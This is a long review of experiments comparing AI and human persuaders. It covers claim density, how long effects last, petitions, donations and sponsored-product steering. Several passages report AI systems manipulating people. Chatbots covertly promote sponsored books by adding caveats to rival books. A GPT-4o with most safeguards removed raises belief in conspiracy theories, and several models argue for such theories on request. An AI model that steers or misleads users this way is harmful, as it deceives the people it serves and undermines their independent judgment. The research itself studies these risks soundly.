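In the earliest comparisons, people read a single argument written by a person or a language model, and researchers compared how much each changed readers' views. In Anthropic's early study, *measuring model persuasiveness*, newer models were more persuasive than older ones. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts on divisive US political issues, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall, and more persuasive on some issues.

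*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different rating scales, it divided each difference between AI and human persuaders by the standard deviation of people's answers. The average was 0.02 in AI's favour. On a scale from 0 to 100 where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is only

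0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points

and it could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The results varied much more from study to study than chance would explain. After adjusting for the model and the subject, the researchers found that AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six numbers from 12 results, so the adjustment may partly reflect noise.

Holding a conversation did not at first give AI a clear advantage over human persuaders. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 had a clear lead over people only when it had personal data. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30- to 60-second campaign videos and found no evidence that the chats were more persuasive.

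In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer models on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Conversations with the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a one-minute video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, far more than anyone can say in a minute. Some of their lead may therefore have come from having more time with the listener, which a human in a chat would also have had.

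### Persuaders with money at stake

People may also do badly in these comparisons because they have little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides by results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which other papers cite as Schoenegger and colleagues. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer.

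Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so someone who ignored the persuader would still agree with it about half the time. Claude therefore raised agreement by about 17.5 points, and human persuaders raised it by about 9.9. Claude was ahead when arguing for both right answers (88.6% against 85.1%) and wrong ones (45.7% against 35.4%).

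Not every model was clearly more persuasive than humans. In a second experiment, quiz takers followed DeepSeek v3 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the first experiment's human persuaders on the same types of question. That difference may be due to chance (p = 0.073), and the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two experiments.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. If Claude learned anything about the quiz takers over ten questions,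 the benefit was too small to offset what they were learning about Claude.

### Debaters, canvassers and the general public

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. Three measured opinions on UK policies and one measured donations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the opinion studies, the researchers told all of them to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study.

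The table shows how many points further AI moved listeners than each group of people did, in an analysis that combines the opinion studies.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors at world championship level | 4.6 |
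| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

The experts had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters each held about five practice conversations with real listeners, while the canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points relative to the control group, but AI moved listeners almost twice as far.

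An average could hide a few people who were better than AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best person moved listeners by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. These estimates are uncertain, since the debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first study, and the statistical method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that correction, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

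AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was also significant in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, defined by characteristics such as age and politics. The lead was larger among people who began less favourable to the persuader's side, perhaps partly because people who already agree can't move much further towards it. Among people who initially opposed the policy stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

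### Whether coaching closed the gap

For the second study, 43 of the debaters received a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the system would have written at important moments in their conversations. Compared only with the AI systems in the same study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards.

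Coaching may not explain all of this improvement. The debaters had gained experience in the first study, and 13 of the original 56 did not take part in the coached study. If those 13 were weaker persuaders, the average would have risen even if the tool had no effect. A comparison group of returning debaters without the tool would have shown how much coaching added.

### Donations and the later survey

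Changing what people do may take different skills from changing their opinions. In the fourth study, the researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked to either one of 18 canvassers from the firm or Claude Opus 4.6, typically for about ten minutes. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

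Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave were more generous. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

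The researchers instructed Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation would achieve. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with general information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the donation study doesn't show that any large collection of facts makes people generous. Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion and helping people plan to give. This may only mean that people who felt convinced thought well of everything their partner had done.

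In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. For the opinion studies, 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people divided a new £1 bonus.

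### What happened when AI wrote at human speed

AI's most obvious advantage over the debaters was how much text it could produce in a given time. In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI systems began a reply almost at once and wrote an average of 294 words. For the second study, the researchers added a constrained AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length.

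Making the AI wait was easy, but the models followed length instructions only loosely. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length each day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned sample already collected, the next target is

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words, and halfway through the study a model has averaged 61. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring its final average to 51. The table shows the results.

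| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Persuasive effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | −4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |

The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, though the true difference could plausibly be up to about 1.7 points in either direction. The AI may therefore have kept a small part of its original lead, but not most of it.

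Even with the limits, AI wrote somewhat more than the debaters because its conversations had more turns. Assuming one persuader message per turn, the totals were about 350 words for the constrained AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the unconstrained AI. The tie therefore doesn't come from AI having less text than the debaters.

A study of formal debates also suggests that AI doesn't argue much better than experts. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), independent raters judged debates between a language model and human experts without knowing which debater was the model. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and originality. Raters can choose the winner of a debate without changing their own minds, but they would probably have noticed if the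 AI's arguments were much better.

### The evidence on claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it lets AI raise its claim density. The limits reduced fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The constrained AI wrote less than a fifth as many words but made about a third as many claims, so it made more claims per word.

Across 13 groups of conversations, including both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders. More claims were also associated with greater persuasion among the human groups, so making more claims may help people as well as AI.

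Each further claim probably adds less than the one before. In the *Science* study, an extra claim went with about 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, the constrained AI's drop from 37 claims to 12 would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the reduction was only 4.2. The study's analysis allows for this by using the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. A loss of 4.2 points over about 1.6 halvings implies about 2.6 points per doubling. On this estimate, AI would have to make 74 claims instead of 37 to gain another 2.6 points, and people might not read them all.

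The causal evidence is weaker than the figure of 89% suggests. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to the constrained or unconstrained AI, so the limits clearly reduced persuasion. But the limits changed speed and length together, which also reduced the number of claims, and any of these could have mattered. A listener who waits 92 seconds for each reply in a six-turn conversation spends more than nine minutes waiting, and may lose interest. Long, instant messages may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. The groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, as world-class debaters presumably do from random laypeople, so the correlation across the 13 groups can't separate these possibilities.

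Listeners' ratings only partly fit the information explanation. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each. They also took 6.8 points off ratings of how well people felt understood and 6.4 off ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation. The ratings related to information fell most, but the results could also support the view that AI's advantage comes from making people feel understood.

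Chen and colleagues compared the information instructions from the *Science* study with a simple request to persuade, and found that the instructions don't always help. GPT-4.1 did worse with the information instructions (12.7 percentage points) than with the simple request (17.1). The other three models did slightly better with the instructions, but those gains may be due to chance. The result doesn't refute the claim-density explanation, because a model told to give information may not make more claims.

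Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees such studies as good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument seem to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People may well have been responding to what looked like evidence, but they largely could not tell whether it was true.

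### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim may make the case slightly more convincing. A long list of claims may make a case look strong even to a listener who doesn't consider each one. Or most claims may have no effect on a particular listener, but the more a persuader makes, the more likely it is that one will convince her.

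A simple calculation shows how far chance alone could take a persuader if this last explanation is right. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that convinces the listener, whatever the other claims are. The chance that at least one of n claims convinces her is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 12 claims this is 46%, and with 37 it is 85%. The persuader doesn't need to know anything about her, or even which claim worked.

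The 5% chance per claim is invented, and a somewhat higher figure fits the experiment better. At 5%, the constrained AI would have only 54% of the unconstrained AI's effect (46 ÷ 85). In the experiment it had roughly 70% (9.7 of 13.9 points). A 9% chance per claim would produce about that ratio, if everyone who was convinced moved equally far. Claims in a real conversation also overlap. If six of them concern road deaths, a listener who doesn't care about the first probably won't care about the other five, so 37 claims may amount to far fewer separate chances to convince someone.

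The same calculation shows that making more claims can make up for knowing less about the listener. A persuader limited to 12 claims would need each to have about a 15% chance of convincing her, three times the original chance, to match 37 claims chosen without knowledge of the listener. The table shows how much this knowledge would help each persuader.

| Chance that each claim convinces her | 12 claims | 37 claims |
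|---|---|---|
| 5% (no knowledge of the listener) | 46% | 85% |
| 15% (claims chosen to suit her) | 86% | 99.8% |

Knowing the listener raises the slower persuader's chance of success by 40 percentage points but the faster one's by only 15. A canvasser with time for only a few arguments therefore gains much more from finding out what matters to the listener than does an AI system that can mention almost everything. This may be one reason personal data have added so little in experiments with AI.

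If listeners instead respond to how strong the case looks, knowing what they care about would help even less, because a claim could persuade them without concerning any of it. An experiment could test this by giving one group of listeners 12 claims chosen for them, another 12 chosen at random, and a third all 37. If the chosen claims worked as well as the full list, finding the right argument would matter more than giving many.

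### What this implies about modelling the listener

AI beat the debaters, but it only tied with them when it had to write as little as they did. If it had been winning by reading listeners better, it should have kept a clear lead, because it could still choose which point to answer and which argument to use next. The tie is the best evidence in the experiments that better reading of listeners was not the main source of AI's lead.

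A tie with human debaters doesn't show that the AI systems had no model of individual listeners. The systems may have understood listeners better than the debaters did but argued less well in short messages. They were also instructed to persuade with information, which may not be the best use of 55 words. A brief question about what worries the listener might have worked better. And the debaters presumably adapted to their listeners, so the tie could mean that both sides were good at adapting.

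The human persuaders' methods also give little support to the idea that listening is the key to persuasion. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories and questions when a listener seemed hard to convince, which would make those methods look less effective than they are. Moore and colleagues' MindGames results also give little support to the importance of listening, since o3 persuaded many human listeners while asking very few questions.

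An experiment in Germany's ZEW economic research series comes closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of adapting it to the listener. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. One group chatted with GPT-4o, another chatted with a human persuader who could earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's mind, and a third read a fixed text. GPT-4o and the human persuaders received the arguments in that text, though the human persuaders didn't have to use them.

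All three methods, including a text that couldn't respond to its readers, reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. People felt that the GPT-4o chatbot addressed their individual concerns better than the other methods did. But once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how far they trusted the source, that feeling did not predict whether they changed their minds.

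This supports the view that information matters more than adjusting to the listener, but it fits the claim-density explanation less well. The human persuaders had to type their arguments, so they probably made fewer claims than the text or GPT-4o, yet they did just as well. The comparison is also fairly imprecise because each group had fewer than 300 listeners, and moving someone to the middle may be easier than winning them over. But the far larger *Science* study found that conversation with GPT-4o moved people further than a 200-word message from the same model.

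None of these studies compares an AI system that makes 37 claims in a fixed order, whatever the listener writes, with one that makes the same number but chooses each in response to the listener. That comparison would show how much adapting to the listener adds to persuasion when the amount of information stays the same.

### Whether confidence explains the lead

Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that AI succeeds because it sounds more certain. They counted maximizers, which are words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express the highest possible degree. Claude used more of them than people did, and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement.

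The researchers estimated how much of Claude's lead this could explain by multiplying two numbers. Claude's score for maximizers was 0.15 higher than people's, and each additional point on that measure went with 10.4 percentage points more agreement:

0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The estimate from unrounded figures is 1.5 points, less than a fifth of Claude's lead. It is only a correlation, because nobody randomly varied how confident the persuaders sounded. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

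Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, so throughput could have mattered here as well. When Liu and colleagues analysed length and several features of style together, maximizers were still significantly associated with Claude's lead, but length was not. The estimated contribution of length was larger, at 4.8 points, but much less certain. The analysis therefore can't rule out that length mattered more than maximizers, and it measured length in words, not in the number of claims.

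Confidence does not explain Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Their AI systems used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this and other markers of certainty did not reduce AI's lead. The difference may come from the tasks. A person who doesn't know which of two quiz answers is right may reasonably trust whoever sounds sure, but someone who has an opinion on a policy has less reason to treat confidence as evidence and may want reasons to change her mind.

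### Where AI's lead might disappear

If AI persuades better than people because it produces more text in the same time, its lead depends on how people communicate. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Outside an experiment, a canvasser could paste prepared answers to common objections and send 300 words in seconds. That might remove much of AI's advantage without making the canvasser any better at understanding people.

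Speech would also reduce AI's speed advantage, because people talk much faster than they type, while an AI system can't speak 300 words as quickly as it can display them. In person, a persuader can also use tone of voice and facial expression. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that make a large benefit from these cues less likely. One found that video was only slightly more effective than text for political messages, and the other found that attentive listening over video did not make persuaders more effective.

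The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to their listeners. A friend or family doctor may need only one sentence to persuade someone who would ignore 37 claims from a stranger. Friends also know a great deal about each other, so these experiments can't show how much long acquaintance would help a human persuader, or an AI system that someone has used every day for years.

Like the *Science* study, these experiments paid their listeners, and many people would close the chat much sooner without the money. The unconstrained AI might still do well in a shorter conversation, since it makes nearly six claims per message. But a listener who gets a long message from an unknown sender may not read any of it.

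The evidence so far gives little reason to think that some of Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners would have resisted if they had known they were talking to AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same policy message with a label naming an AI model as its author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. That experiment used single messages on subjects few people have strong views about, so people might react differently to a long chatbot conversation about something they care about.

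## Whether short-term changes become lasting influence

Most of the ratings that show AI persuading people better than humans do were collected within minutes of a conversation. A campaign for the 20 mph limit needs people to agree in the spring, when the council votes. If a 10-point gain lasts until then, a system that can only choose a good next reply has influenced a distant event without forecasting past the end of the chat. If the gain fades within weeks, the system has to talk to people repeatedly, and its influence depends on whether they keep answering. Such fading would fit Barak and Edelman's view that extra intelligence helps less over long horizons.

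### How much remains after weeks and months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the most lasting effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI system argued against it. They believed the theory less afterwards, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

Political opinions seem to drift back sooner. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 US adults talked to an AI system that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved people by a couple of points out of 100, more than he would expect from a campaign video. About a third of the effect remained a month later. In a commentary, *AI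 chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai take this as evidence that the first changes weren't just fleeting, though the remaining effect was at most 1 point.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis, followed people for 18 weeks. One group talked to GPT-3.5, which argued for legalising the sale of kidneys in messages of up to 100 words, and each person could reply three times. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead. On a scale from 1 to 9, the chatbot group moved about 0.6 points towards legalisation straight afterwards. Among those who still answered after 18 weeks, the chatbot group was 0.32 points above its starting point and the control group was 0.04 below.

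Sheen concludes that conversational AI can produce long-term change, because the chatbot group's rise was statistically significant and the control group's change was not. That doesn't establish a difference between the groups, however. When Sheen compared them directly, the difference was no longer significant at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or at 18 (p = 0.15). The persuasive effect at 18 weeks was

0.32 − (−0.04) = 0.36 points

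and a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the plausible range at −0.1 to 0.9. The effect may have disappeared, or all of it may have lasted.

The table sets these results beside those of the two large UK studies.

| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All |
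| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | About 1 month | About a third |
| Sheen | Kidney sales | 18 weeks | Anywhere from none to all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policies | Typically 10 months | 14% |

### How dropout distorts a follow-up

The people who answer a follow-up survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a persuader's listeners still hold 6 points of their gain after a month and the other half have lost all of theirs, so the true average is 3. If 80% of the first half answer the survey and only 40% of the second half do, the average among those who answer is

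(0.8 × 6 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 4 points

The survey would then overstate the lasting effect by a third. It would understate the effect if the people whose views had changed most were less likely to answer.

Sheen's sample shrank from 632 people to 350. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' article, asked how many participants had dropped out by the one-month survey and whether those who stayed in the conversations were already more open to AI.

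In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to a human returned at similar rates. That alone would not rule out bias, since different kinds of people could have dropped out of each group. But AI's lead also held when the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had tended to leave, and when they tested how much the missing answers could have changed the result. Together, these checks make a large bias less likely.

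### Why some changes might last

According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a well-known theory in psychology, people keep a new opinion longer if they reached it by thinking through the arguments than if they relied on a superficial cue, such as the speaker's attractiveness. Sheen argues that conversation encourages people to think through arguments because they have to put their views into words and answer objections.

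On this theory, AI's long, instant messages might produce less durable changes than a human persuader's short, slow ones because they leave less time for thought. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect persisted in at least as large a share as the human persuaders' did. They also argue that changes lasting months are hard to explain as careless answers or attempts to please the researchers.

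In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their views more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Vivid memories may help a change last, but people may also remember a conversation more vividly because it changed their minds.

How long a change lasts could also depend on the subject, since people may hear opposing arguments more often on some subjects than on others. Someone persuaded to support a speed limit may hear complaints about it every week, while the case for a moon landing conspiracy theory may not come up again for months. That would fit the contrast between conspiracy theories and policies in the table, although the studies also differ in their participants, AI systems and methods.

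Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how a rebuttal affects beliefs that an AI system has promoted. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Those participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

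A large change in belief can therefore be easy to reverse. But few people outside an experiment get an immediate, point-by-point correction from the same kind of system that misled them. The researchers rightly corrected everyone right away, so we can't tell from the experiment how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

### From opinions to actions

Fading matters less if the listener acts first. A signature stays on a petition after the signer has forgotten why she signed.

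*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI systems tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. People counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address through a form on a separate website. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

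The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 4.9% of their bonus. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

People who signed also agreed to receive emails from the organisation. One short conversation can therefore give a campaign a way to contact a listener again, even if the campaign has not planned what to say next.

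The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI system choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

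One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Suppose 50 of 100 listeners already support a petition. A message full of facts might win over ten of the others, and so look better in an opinion survey, without getting anyone to sign. A message about how to sign might get ten existing supporters to sign but change nobody's opinion.

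Supplying more information may be the main reason AI changes people's opinions, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they act, which limits what the evidence on claim density can explain.

The correlations are imprecise because they compare few conditions. With 15 independent conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5. With eight, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with values from −0.6 to 0.8. The experiments therefore give no evidence that the two effects are correlated, but they can't rule out a moderate link.

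They also don't show that changes in opinion and action are unrelated within a person. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. People whose belief moved further also tended to change more in what they would share. The correlation was 0.41 when the AI system argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it.

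The AI systems changed what people would post more when arguing against a theory than when arguing for one. After the AI system argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, which may be due to chance, although both systems had raised belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Participants wrote only mock posts, so the experiment can't show what they would really have shared.

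People can also buy something before an effect fades. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
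| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chat format alone made little difference. Sponsored books did best when the chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or kept those descriptions brief and flat, though the researchers didn't randomly assign these tactics. A chatbot can use both tactics without making a false claim or accounting for anything after the sale.

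The experiment measured which book people chose, not whether they would spend money. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of people kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, but some of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its purpose.

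### What one exposure and one rating miss

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that the standard experiment treats persuasion as something a message does to an individual, an idea that communication scholars have challenged for decades. They argue that persuasion unfolds over time and includes what people later do, what information they look for and how they understand whoever is talking to them.

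In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study, some participants resisted because they found the chatbot gullible. One told the chatbot that it believed anything written down, and another thought it saw the world as much better than it is. The same reply may sound like expert advice to one person and a company script to another, and ratings taken before and after the conversation won't show how each person heard it.

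Differences of this kind limit how far the measured averages apply to other settings, but don't invalidate the averages themselves. If a scandal made people more suspicious of AI, the same chatbot using the same arguments might persuade far fewer of them.

Follow-up surveys partly address the objection. By the time listeners rate a policy again, they have been exposed to friends, newspapers and rival campaigns for months, so their ratings already reflect some of the pull back towards their old views. But the surveys don't measure influence that spreads to people outside the study, such as when a listener persuades her sister.

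### Whether repeated conversations add up

A single exposure also reveals little about an assistant that someone talks to every week. A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the effects of separate conversations accumulate. Suppose one conversation moves a listener by 10 points and, roughly as in the two UK studies, 40% of that remains after one month and 15% after ten. A constant rate of decay can't produce both figures. An effect that shrank to 40% of its size every month would be down to 0.001 points after ten months. The figures fit better if most of the gain fades quickly and a small part stays:

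effect after t months = 1.5 + 8.5 × 0.294ᵗ

This assumes that the 1.5 points never fade, and it combines studies that used different AI systems. The table shows how many points the listener would be from her original view if she had one conversation a month for a year.

| What each further conversation does | One month after the last | Ten months after the last |
|---|---|---|
| There are no further conversations | 4.0 | 1.5 |
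| Brings her back to 10 points above her original view | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Adds 80% as much as the one before | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Adds as much as the first | 21.5 | 18.0 |

If later conversations only refresh the first, a year of contact has no more lasting effect than a single conversation. If the effects add up fully, twelve short conversations produce a lasting gain of 18 points, and the persuader never has to plan beyond the end of each one. That total depends on how much of each conversation's effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 1.9 points remained after months, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. Across that range, the total gain would be about 4 to 31 points.

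Carrillo and colleagues' four-week study of Italian adults comes closest to testing the effect of repeated conversations. Each week, participants had a ten-turn conversation with the same AI system about the same subject. Their conviction in their original opinion changed little from week to week, which is evidence against effects simply accumulating. However, the chat page encouraged participants to look for mistakes in the system's replies, and the study had no comparison group that had only one conversation. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four sessions, so the results come from unusually patient participants.

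Other findings suggest that repeated contact with AI could make a listener either more sceptical or more trusting. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive as people answered more questions. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. The conversations also raised people's trust in AI, even when the system had misled them and they didn't yet know it. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one, four or twelve persuasive conversations, then assessed everyone months after the last, would show which effect is larger.

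### Reach and attention

Repetition requires people to keep talking to the system. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were usually paid, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI system would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) therefore cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

The average effect on a whole population depends on how many people a persuader reaches:

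average change = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, it moves the average voter by 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves people by 0.5 points but reaches half of all voters moves the average voter by 0.25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A campaign may therefore gain more by finding a larger audience than by improving its chatbot. Identity checks on messaging services and social networks could make it harder for AI systems to reach a larger audience.

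Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them discuss politics. Users start these conversations themselves and often come back, so a company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it. Even a small persuasive effect could therefore reach many people, and it could grow if the effects of repeated conversations add up.

How much influence such a company has also depends on which positions its system will argue for. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for a conspiracy theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were told to, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by an average of 14 points.
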